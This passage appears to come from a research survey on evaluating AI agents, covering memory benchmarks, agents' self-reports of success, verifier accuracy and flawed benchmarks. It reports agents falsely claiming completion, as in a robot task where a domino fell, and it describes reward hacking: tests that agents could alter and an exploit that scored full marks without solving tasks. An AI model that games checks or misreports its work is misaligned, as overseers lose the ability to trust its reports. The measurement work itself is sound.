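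Agents can also rely on a stored history instead of checking what is true now. *Momento* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on service tasks that continue over several sessions. The most consistent model, Gemma 4 31B, solved 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48% in all three. The most common failure was a missing tool call, often one to look up information such as the customer's current membership benefits. The researchers suggest that agents assumed information from the old sessions was still current. But the scoring also requires the expected lookups, so some runs scored as failures may have ended with the right result.

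DolphinBench applies two of the controls when selecting its tasks. It simulates several years of messages from a chief executive, an engineer and a product manager, then sets 600 tasks in simulated apps. In one, the executive asks for a small latte for pickup, and the agent has to order from the café she mentioned months before. The researchers kept a task only if GPT-5.6 Luna passed it twice with the relevant messages and failed it twice without them.

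The best system, Mem0 with GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 70.7% of the tasks. The same model had passed every task when given the right messages, so memory failures probably account for most of the missing 29 points, although some tasks may have passed selection by luck. We can't conclude the same about Claude Sonnet 5, which completed 26% to 36% of the tasks in Claude Code, because nobody reports how it does when given the right messages. Rathi and colleagues work for Mem0, so they have an interest in the ranking.

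In November, Khan, Rahnema and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Memanto on DolphinBench for AI Agents* that Memanto, a rival to Mem0, scored 83.8% at about a ninth of Mem0's cost. Several of them work for Memanto's maker. They used a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, with different settings, and they acknowledge that the gain can't be credited to the memory system alone. The obvious next test would be to run Mem0 with the same model and settings.

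### Do long context windows make memory tests unnecessary?

A separate memory store, and any test of it, may seem pointless if a model can read its whole history, and several results support this. In Yadav's experiments, the 27-billion-parameter model answered 464 of the 500 LongMemEval questions from the whole history and 463 with the memory system, which gave it about a fifth as much text. Reading the whole history beat every existing memory system on AMA-Bench, and no kind of memory beat it on MERIT's changed facts with GPT-4.1.

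These histories all fit in the context window. In AMA-Bench's simulated worlds, accuracy with the whole history in context fell sharply once the history exceeded 32,000 tokens. That threshold comes from older Qwen models and has probably risen, since GPT-4o scored only 60.6% in 2024 on the LongMemEval histories that a small model now handles well. In MemoryArena's web searches, where one session can exceed 120,000 tokens, the same model completed 6% of tasks with the whole history and 28% with a simple keyword search over it. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) uses histories of 25 million to 115 million tokens, far more than ordinary context windows hold.

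A larger context window also leaves the last of the four steps untested. In the *STALE* test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both the old and the new remark in context throughout, so neither had to retrieve anything, but they scored 16% and 55% overall. Similarly, the shop's agent could have the January and May messages in context and still copy the address from the last coffee order.

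## Can agents tell whether they have succeeded?

An agent can fail to use information it already has. It can ship an order to a customer's old address when the new one is in its context, or report success when its context includes an image showing its mistake. To measure how well an agent judges its own work, an evaluator has to record both what the agent did and what it reported.

| What the agent reports | Task done | Task not done |
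|---|---|---|
| Success | Correct success claim | False success |
| Failure | Underclaim | Honest failure |
| Nothing | Unreported success | Unreported failure |

In an *underclaim*, the agent reports failure on a task it completed. At the refund desk, this could lead a colleague to pay the customer again. The last row covers agents that run out of time or steps before making any claim. These runs are counted separately because the agent neither admitted failure nor made a false claim.

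### What an unreported failure costs

Suppose three AI agents each handle 100 refund requests for an airline and complete 80, so a benchmark would score them equally. Agent A reports all 20 of its failures, agent B reports success every time, and agent C reports 14 of its 20 failures. Looking up a refund costs the airline $3 in staff time, issuing one by hand costs $10, and a customer who never gets their money costs $100.

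| Agent | False claims among success claims | Cost if staff trust every success claim | Cost if staff check every success claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 80 | $200 | $440 |
| B | 20 of 100 | $2,000 | $500 |
| C | 6 of 86 | $740 | $458 |

With agent A, staff can go straight to the 20 failures and spend $200 fixing them. With agent B, the cheapest option is to look up all 100 refunds, which brings the total to $500. Agent C reports 70% of its failures but saves only $42 compared with agent B, because staff still have to check 86 success claims to find the six false ones.

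If *f* is the share of success claims that are false, *M* the cost of a failure nobody finds, *r* the cost of a repair and *c* the cost of a check, then checking a claim pays when:

f × (M − r) > c

Here the threshold is 3 ÷ 90, or 3.3%. Most of the saving comes below that rate, where staff can stop checking. They also need to know *f*, which they can learn only from earlier runs that someone checked.

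### Seeing the failure and reporting success

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with simulated robot arms, such as setting up a chain of dominoes or finding a fake coin with a balance. Each task had 13 versions, which differed in the commands available for moving the robot. Reaching the goal did not end a run, and the agent received no verdict from the benchmark, so it had to decide when to declare the task complete or give up.

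| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognised as failures | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| True completions that the judge confirmed | 95.4% | 98.7% |

The judge was GPT-6 Astra in a new context. It received the instructions and the last camera images the agent received before declaring the task complete, but none of the agent's own account. In one run, the agent in Codex had to stand dominoes in a chain leading to a bell. It reported that it had placed four upright dominoes and that "one blue domino fell during handling", but still declared the task complete. The judge identified the fallen domino in the same images and ruled that the chain was broken.

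The harness sends new images after every reply that moves an arm, so the agent usually had a recent picture without asking for one, and looking again might not have helped. In most of these false claims, the agent had the evidence it needed but did not use it to decide whether it had finished. In Codex, the same model even served as both agent and judge.

The last three rows of the table cover only 23 of the tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks where the judge could not reliably recognise success from a final image, such as playing a tune, and a seventh that neither agent solved. The judge's figures therefore apply to tasks with a visible result.

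The experiment also does not show why the judge did better. It may have done better because it did not see the history of plans and attempted moves, or because its only job was to decide whether the task had succeeded. Asking the agent whether the task had succeeded, with that history still in its context, would help separate the two explanations.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked software agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information, but the differences were not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the most realistic estimates.

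Bai and colleagues also had the harness report whether each grasp or placement had worked. The share of failed runs that ended with the agent claiming completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, and to 75.0% when the harness also retried failed actions. But each condition had only 60 runs, and the published rates imply 14, 13 and 15 false claims. The last percentage is lower only because more runs failed. Checking individual actions is a poor substitute for checking the whole task, because a robot can place every domino successfully and still leave a gap in the chain.

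### Finishing a task without reporting it

An agent can also reach its goal and fail to notice. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called VIGIL, in which a model moves through simulated houses to do tasks such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The model sees one first-person image per step and gets no signal that an action worked. It must end with a report, such as "success" or "off", which a program compares with the true state.

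VIGIL gives two scores. The first counts runs in which the world ended up in the required state, and the second counts only those that also ended with a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B were almost equal on the first, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but scored 37.1% and 17.4% on the second. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs but never reported it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps.

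A model's reports can be unreliable even when the gap between its two scores is small. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.2% and 21.1%, but 69.9% of its runs ended in a false report. The gap is small because it counts only runs that reached the goal, and few did. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the model had made no measurable progress. The models may have misjudged the scene or used "success" as a way to stop, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

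Telling the models when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked helped some of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 13.9 percentage points more often and correctly reported doing so 13.0 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports 23 points less often, but it gave no report 8.5 points more often, and its score for correctly reported success rose by only 0.9. This feedback therefore improved reports mainly in models that already tended to report what they had achieved.

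### Counting the runs that end in silence

In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents control a simulated two-armed robot by calling commands or writing short programs. Each system attempted each of 25 tasks three times. An agent ends a run by calling a command that includes a field for whether it succeeded. The table covers the failed runs of the three strongest systems.

| System | Failed runs | Honest failure | False success | No claim |
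|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 20 of 75 | 70.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | 38 of 75 | 36.8% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 of 75 | 29.3% | 26.8% | 43.9% |

About 27% of Claude Opus 5's claims of success were false in each harness, compared with 5% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 seems to make fewer false claims in Claude Code than in the other harness, but it also ran out of steps or simulated time more often there, so it had fewer chances to claim anything. Underclaims were rare, with one by GPT-6 Astra and one by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

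Runs that end without a claim matter even more across all nine systems. Of 491 failed runs, 345 ended without a claim. In 74 the agent falsely claimed success, and in 72 it honestly reported failure. False successes were therefore 15% of all failures but 51% of failures with a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim in 75 attempts, but it made no claim in 70 of them, so its low count is not evidence of good judgment.

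GPT-6 Astra's results also differ sharply between the two robot benchmarks. Using a Codex harness in both, it claimed success in 15% of its 20 failed runs on CodeActionBench and 70.9% of its failed runs on RUIBench. The tasks differ, and 20 runs is a small sample. The commands for ending a run may also matter. RUIBench has separate commands for declaring completion and giving up, while CodeActionBench has a single stop command in which the agent reports the outcome. If agents are reluctant to choose "give up", CodeActionBench's design would produce more honest reports. Nobody has tested this by changing only the command.

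### From simulated robots to software

The rates from all three robot benchmarks come from simulations. Bai and colleagues also ran 650 trials on a real arm, but to compare success rates between sets of commands, not to measure false claims. On five matched tasks, success fell from 80.0% in simulation to 39.4% on the real arm for Claude Code, and from 75.4% to 56.9% for Codex. More failures create more opportunities for false claims, but how often agents make them on real robots is unknown.

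*Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that VIGIL's separation of finishing from reporting applies to software as well, because the same defect appears in systems that share no tools or harness. This is a good reason to expect the same kind of error, and the false successes in customer service and coding support that expectation, but the rates may differ. Software agents sometimes dismiss evidence much as the domino agent did. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes three failed coding tasks in which the agent dismissed the item that the grader later marked as failed. In another case, an agent had to devise its own test for a simulated console. After real repairs had removed most of the mismatch, it removed the rest by comparing frame 60 of one version with frame 40 of the other.

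Changes in the environment can make an agent's claims less reliable too. *StressWeb* (2026) altered websites so that familiar actions no longer worked as expected. Agents completed far fewer tasks but claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

A software agent can often check its work more precisely than a robot can. A refund query can return an exact amount, whereas a 2 cm error in the position of a T-shirt spans only about eight pixels in one of RUIBench's cameras. But the robot receives an image of the table after each move, while the refund agent sees the refund records only if it queries them. Skipping the final check is therefore probably more harmful in software, because the agent may have no evidence at all of whether it succeeded.

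Evaluators of software agents should also record separately whether a check revealed an error and whether the agent noticed it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) does this by classifying the output of an agent's first check. If the agent prints a file that visibly contradicts the task, the check counts as exposing an error even if the agent carries on.

### Reporting progress during a run

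Many harnesses rely on a signal from the model to know when to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 use such a signal to determine whether to continue. In one telecom run, the task required an internet speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The model signaled that the task was done when the speed was 27.5, and the harness stopped.

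To test how accurately agents report their progress, Wang and colleagues modified τ²-bench to require that every message to the customer end with a tag for one of four stages: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. A program replayed each conversation to determine the true stage. Before the first change, it accepted either of the first two tags. The table gives the share of correct tags on telecom tasks for four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

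| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

When the older models made mistakes in the middle of a task, they usually named a stage that had already passed and only occasionally claimed to have finished. GPT-6 Astra made no mid-task errors but often failed to report completion. It wrapped every reply in a data format that the original scoring program could not read, and without a correction for this it would have scored zero at every stage.

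GPT-6 Astra's 48.1% is probably better than it looks. It never reported completion on the 18 occasions when it had passed a case to a human, or on the 42 when the problem was fixed but the customer had not yet confirmed it. The published counts imply that it was right on 65 of the other 75, or 87%. Waiting for a customer to confirm that their phone works is often sensible, but a harness that relied on the tag would keep the agent running longer than necessary.

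The pattern may differ for agents that control robots or simulated bodies. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models became worse at judging their current progress as tasks went on. Their predictions of the final outcome improved, but they still overestimated it at the end.

#### What the reports cost

Requiring agents to report their progress can also interfere with their work. Wang and colleagues compared two harnesses on 12 scripted tasks, with eight models and six repeats. The first required a progress marker and ended the run if it was missing. The second required no marker and checked only whether the agent had called a tool. Agents completed 40.8% of tasks with the first harness and 53.8% with the second. In the first harness, missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%.

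The harnesses also had different rules for stopping, so the 13-point gap can't be attributed to writing progress reports alone. Leaving out one small Qwen model, which completed 2 of 72 runs with markers and 51 without, reduces the gap to about five points. Another Qwen model did better with markers. In a separate test of nine models, asking for reports clearly lowered the quality of the visible answers for only one. A harness that prompted the model again when a marker was missing, instead of ending the run, might avoid much of the loss.

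### Looking for reasons not to act

Agents can also test an action before taking it, when a mistake is still easy to fix. They usually confirm that the conditions for the action hold. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wrong action can pass every such check. In its example, an agent has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list, but one guest on the list had cancelled by message. Looking for evidence that the payment requests were wrong would lead the agent to ask whether everyone on the list had come.

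Their method, BlackSwan, interrupts any action that would change the environment and has the model go through three steps:

1. **Expect:** state what the action should achieve.
2. **Suspect:** list specific ways in which it could be wrong, before looking at any new evidence.
3. **Test:** look for evidence of each suspicion without changing anything, and withhold the action if one is confirmed.

Before issuing a $686 refund, the agent could check the refund records in case the customer has already received the money, and reread the conversation in case they asked for a different card. It can't test for some problems beforehand, such as a dropped connection, so it still needs to check the result.

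On AppWorld's harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% with no checking and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best competing method, which looks for support for an action, reached 69.8%. A comparison with the model's extended reasoning switched off shows that looking for evidence against an action, rather than for it, explains only part of BlackSwan's lead.

| Question the model asks | Concerns written down before checking | Concerns formed during checking |
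|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong added 5.6 points when the model wrote its concerns down first, and almost nothing otherwise. Writing concerns down helped with either question. A plausible reason is that the model has to give a verdict on every item in a written list, so it can't skip a difficult one.

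On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an agent without checks, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. The fourth model, GLM-5.3-Flash, already completed 77.5% of the tasks without checks and improved to 83.5% with BlackSwan, so the strongest agents may gain less. When instructions are ambiguous, BlackSwan can also keep flagging a doubt that only the user could settle.

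All of this evidence comes from software. The closest test to a robot was a simulated household that the agent controls through text commands. Success there rose from 98.8% to 99.5%, but the starting rate was too high for the test to show whether the method would help a physical robot. A physical robot also can't always examine an object without moving it.

BlackSwan also tests the agent's decision to finish. It rejected that decision in 2.9% of successful tasks and 20.7% of failed ones, so in most failed tasks the agent finished without BlackSwan rejecting the decision. The most common remaining error was failing to make a required change. A check on proposed changes can easily miss this error because there is no proposal to examine. The airline agent that never called the refund tool made the same kind of error, and a harness would have caught it only by treating the closing message as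 an action to test.

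## How far can the graders be trusted?

A verifier can pass a run that failed (a *false positive*) or fail a run that succeeded (a *false negative*). At the refund desk, a verifier that relies on the agent's closing message gives a false positive when the message reports a refund that doesn't exist. A script that accepts only refunds to the original card gives a false negative when the customer asked for airline credit and got it.

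### Correcting a score for grading errors

An evaluator who knows how often a verifier makes each mistake can correct an average score. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, *t* the true-positive rate (the share of successful runs that the verifier passes) and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of failed runs that it passes). The observed pass rate is then *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives:

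p = (observed rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

Suppose a verifier passes 60% of an agent's runs, with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The true success rate is (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or about 53%. Out of 100 runs, the verifier passed about 51 of the 53 successes and nine of the 47 failures, but the formula can't be used to identify those nine.

The error rates come from runs that people graded by hand, so they are uncertain too. If the 20% came from 100 failed runs, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be between 12% and 28%, which would put the corrected success rate between 58% and 48%. The uncertainty grows as *t* and *f* get closer, because the formula divides by their difference.

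The correction can make a score worse if the error rates come from a different agent. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested verifiers on two agents' attempts at 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of OSWorld. One verifier was a model that read up to 15 screenshots from each run. The published figures imply these rates:

| Agent | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed |
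|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the weaker agent | about 79% | about 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger agent | about 88% | about 25% |

This verifier passed 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, close to the true success rate of about 65%. Correcting the 66% with the verifier's error rates on the weaker agent would give 81%. The stronger agent's failures may look more like successes to the verifier. The verifier was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have favoured runs by the same model.

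### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In July 2025, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for trusting a benchmark score:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.
- **Outcome validity:** a positive score means that the agent really completed the task.

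Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific questions, such as whether the agent can reach the answers and whether the tests cover unusual cases. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On 38% of tasks, the correct result is an unchanged database | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
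| SWE-Lancer, paid programming jobs | The agent could alter the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The text check ignored wrong additions to an answer, and an LLM judge accepted some empty replies | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
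| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Real websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

τ-bench deliberately includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that sent only empty replies passed these tasks without applying any ticket rules. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent that used GPT-4o. A do-nothing agent is easy to run, and its score is a better baseline than zero.

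The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in websites. For one type of attack, the verifier only looked for a certain command in a log, without confirming that it had run. Fixing this removed an overestimate of 32.5 points. The researchers found another fault because agents succeeded at one type of attack suspiciously often, and fixing that lowered success rates by 10%.

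Other benchmarks have gone through several rounds of repair. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. Outside audits also led to repairs of Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and τ-bench. Even so, one exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks, because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent's work could modify.

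### Verifiers see only part of the state

Like an agent, a verifier works from observations. It sees what its designer gave it, which may not include the fact that matters.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tests agents on 555 customer-service and business tasks from the software company Salesforce. In one task, a customer pays $15.50 and should earn 155 loyalty points. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took the payment and correctly reported the points. When the simulated customer asked for details that the tools had not returned, the agent withdrew its report and ran the whole checkout again. The run passed the checks on the agent's replies, its actions and their order. It failed only the check of the final records, because the customer had 310 points.

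The LLM judge in this benchmark reads only the customer's instructions and the agent's replies. Across 16 systems, about 10% of the runs on tasks with a required reply passed the judge but failed at least one programmed check.

Programmed checks can miss things too, since they read only the records that someone thought to include. Only 45 of the 555 tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench include a check that particular records stayed the same.

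On a desktop computer, the final screenshot may not show whether the agent saved a file or changed a setting. The verifier that Cui and colleagues built, VAGEN, therefore gathers evidence in stages:

1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and gives a verdict if these settle the matter.
2. Otherwise, it looks back at screenshots from particular steps.
3. If it is still unsure, it runs commands or opens the application itself.

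For a task such as buying a book, VAGEN could open the shop's order page and look for the purchase. The table compares it with other verifiers on 361 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, using human judgments as the standard. Most of the counts are calculated from published percentages.

| Verifier | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reading mainly the final screenshot | about 29 | about 65 | 73.8% |
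| Model reading up to 15 screenshots | about 31 | about 28 | 83.7% |
| VAGEN | about 14 | about 11 | 92.9% |
| The benchmark's own scripts | 0 | 34 | about 91% |

VAGEN and the official scripts have similar overall accuracy but make different mistakes. The scripts never passed a failed run, but they rejected about one in seven successful ones. In one task, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed. It chose "Mount Huashan", but the script accepted only variants such as "Mount Hua". In another, the agent changed Chrome's language with a command instead of through the menus, and the script rejected the run. Someone who needs to be sure a pass is real should prefer the scripts, while VAGEN would be fairer to an agent that finds an unexpected solution.

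Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the delivery company Meituan both built VAGEN and ran this comparison. The human standard is also biased towards the scripts, because it used the script's verdict whenever the two human graders disagreed.

Language models can also write the checking programs. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, tested this by running one model in eight harnesses. The programs that worked at all erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. On τ²-bench, agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.79 across the harnesses, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the harness matters for writing checking programs as well as for doing the tasks.

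### Reading the record or inspecting the work

An investment-banking task might ask for a spreadsheet model and a presentation. A script can't judge much of that, so evaluators write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the work either meets or doesn't. Two studies from late 2026 compared verifiers that grade against rubrics.

#### Gandalf

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced Gandalf, a verifier that is itself an agent. After the tested agent has finished, Gandalf works on a copy of the files and decides which ones to open and what code to run. It can also query the environment's tools but can't change the original work.

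The team works for Handshake AI, which built both test sets. One has 2,464 criteria for 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers graded each criterion and agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The other, an internal set, has 396 criteria for personal-assistant tasks such as sending messages and managing a calendar.

| Verifier | How it gathers evidence | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, assistant | Cost of grading the assistant set |
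|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Opens files and queries tools, choosing each step | 9.2% | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| AutoRubric | Reads the full trajectory | 11.1% | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from files that changed | 10.3% | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Opens files in a planned workflow | 18.5% | 19.8% | $12.12 |

Inspecting the agent's work reduced grading errors less than one might expect. AutoRubric never opens a file, but its error rate was only about two percentage points higher than Gandalf's on both sets of tasks, and it cost less than a fifth as much on the assistant tasks. Agent-as-a-Judge made about twice as many errors as Gandalf on the banking tasks, even though it opens files. The trajectory already contains every tool reply, which is often enough to tell whether the agent sent a message or wrote a number.

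The cost comparison reverses for long banking trajectories. AutoRubric resends the whole trajectory for every criterion, and grading a single task with GPT-5.4 cost $189. Gandalf graded all 24 banking tasks for $9.81 with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Running the agents on those tasks cost $14.36, so grading can be a large part of an evaluation's budget.

#### SAURON

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) argues that a verifier must compare the final state with the trajectory. In one example, an assistant saves a report that gives the user's Amazon spending as $1,147. The report looks fine on its own, but the account data the assistant retrieved shows $1,832.48.

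The verifier, SAURON, looks up small pieces of the state and the trajectory as it needs them. A separate step checks each claim it proposes, such as "the report gives $1,147", against the claim's source. SAURON can base its verdict only on claims that pass. If it runs out of budget before deciding, it marks the criterion as unmet.

The study used 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant runs by Claude Opus 4.8. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria that a verifier finds with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are correct. The researchers also made 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one containing a deliberate fault, such as an invented claim. All the verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol.

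| Verifier | F1 | Cost of grading the 100 runs | Faults caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 0.96 | $298 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | 0.92 | $388 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, given the trajectory | – | – | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | 0.92 | $2,058 | 58% | 50% |
| AutoRubric, given only the final reply | 0.65 | $76 | 51% | 68% |
| AutoRubric, given the trajectory | – | – | 84% | 13% |
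| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.52 | $235 | 78% | 42% |

The last two columns relate to the correction formula, which divides by *t* − *f*, the share of faults caught minus the share of clean runs flagged. For SAURON this difference is 0.95, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate stays at about one point after correction. For Gandalf without the trajectory it is 0.09, and the same error grows to 11 points.

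The test's design partly explains Gandalf's weak result on the faults, since many were visible only in the trajectory, which Gandalf doesn't normally read. But for faults where an agent's action had silently failed to change anything, Gandalf and AutoRubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones even with the trajectory, while SAURON separated the two perfectly.

SAURON's grades differed from the human graders' on only 65 of the 2,586 criteria, or 2.5%. All but three of these differences were over how to read the criterion rather than what had happened. Clearer criteria might therefore improve its accuracy more than better searching would.

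Sanayei and most of the team worked at Scale AI, which also owns the data. Each company's verifier did better than its rivals on data the company had assembled. The results also depend on how the rivals were tested. Handshake AI's study gave AutoRubric the full trajectory, but Scale AI's main comparison gave it only the final reply.

A test on TRAIL, an existing collection of 148 trajectories in which people had marked the errors, is more independent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON located 73% of the marked errors in GAIA runs, compared with 53% for Gandalf. In the SWE-bench runs, SAURON located 43% of the errors and correctly identified both the location and type of only 10%. A verifier that is good at deciding whether a criterion was met may still be poor at explaining a failure in a long coding run.

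### When the test gives away the answer

A test can be accurate and still measure nothing if part of it reveals the answer. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, found this in their own work at the company Blossom AI. Their agent was a program that made decisions as demand and stock levels changed, not a language model. They planted faults in it and compared two methods for identifying the faulty components. They expected the more exact method to do better, but the two gave identical answers in all 12 cases and found the planted fault in nine.

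In all nine audited cases, the verifier's rule about one specific component pointed to the planted fault. Removing the rule barely helped, because the verifier also used a probe that changed the same component and recorded the effect. Neither method had a real choice left to make when it started, so the comparison could not show which was better.

The same thing could happen at the refund desk. If the simulated customer asks "Is it because my card has expired?", the agent no longer has to find out why the refund failed. An evaluator can look for such leaks with paired worlds, as Li did.

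Zhu and Chang replaced their verifier with one that gives no verdict when it has too little evidence. The new verifier accepted 55 of the 72 combinations of component and demand level they tested. It raised no false alarms on the 20 components it could assess, but with so few components, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

### When the simulated user departs from the script

In τ-bench and similar tests, a language model plays the customer, and its mistakes can change the result. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, screens conversations for several of these mistakes. The simulated caller may leave out information the agent needs, give that information and hang up in the same turn, or ask again for something the agent has already done.

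Estimates of how often the test itself goes wrong vary widely. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found errors that could have stopped a correct agent in 4 of 194 runs. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), 4 of 312 replies by the simulated user were wrong. But in *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of this kind of test, the simulated user reportedly made errors serious enough to affect the result in 23.9% of conversations. An LLM judge counted those errors, so differences between the graders may explain part of the gap.

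Low error counts can also be misleading because they often leave out mistakes that help the agent. Barres and colleagues found no errors in the telecom part of τ²-bench that would have prevented the agent from solving a task. *UserProxyBench* (2026) instead checked whether the simulated user had behaved as instructed, and in 39.7% of its telecom runs the agent passed even though the user had not. The user's most common failure across all tasks was giving away information too early, which hardly changed the pass rate. For example, a customer who volunteers the right card number spares the agent from having to find it out.

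*UserProxyBench* tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. Banerjee and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they replaced GPT-6 Luna with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the simulated customer. Average scores for six agents changed by at most two points. Switching customers changed 6.6% to 13.5% of individual verdicts, but 4.9% to 9.6% changed even when the runs were repeated with the same customer. They compared only two simulated users, both recent models, so a weaker one might have made more difference.

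An agent's average score doesn't show whether the simulated user followed its instructions. In the telecom tasks, the GPT-5.5 agent scored 0.947 with both of two simulated users, but one user followed its instructions in 74% of runs and the other in only 47%. Someone comparing two agents should therefore use the same simulated user for both and read a sample of the conversations.

### When the agent satisfies the check but not the goal

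An agent may also pass by cheating, which means meeting the literal test in a way that defeats its purpose. Such a run is a false positive even if the verifier works as designed.

The exploit that Zhang and colleagues describe earned full marks on three benchmarks without solving a task. This extreme case shows what a weak test allows, but not how often agents cheat. Among ordinary runs that passed, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* found violations in 0% to 68%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

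A verifier may have a different false-positive rate for each model. If it misses most cheating, a false-positive rate measured on a model that rarely cheats would be too low for one that often does, and using that rate to correct the second model's score would overstate its success. To compare the two models, an evaluator needs a sample of hand-graded runs from each.

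## How much does one benchmark score say about dependable work?

Even with a perfect verifier, an average success rate may not show how dependable an agent is. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of an airline's refund requests. One is erratic, with a 70% chance of success on every request. The other is steady: it always succeeds on the same 70% of requests and always fails on the rest, perhaps because it can't handle bookings with several passengers.

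An evaluator can distinguish them by running each task *k* times. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If an agent's chance of success on a task is *p* and its runs are independent, then:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
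|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| pass@4 | 99% | 70% |
| pass^4 | 24% | 70% |

These two agents are the extremes. Any agent that averages 70% has a pass^4 between 24% and 70%, and the average alone doesn't determine where in that range it falls.

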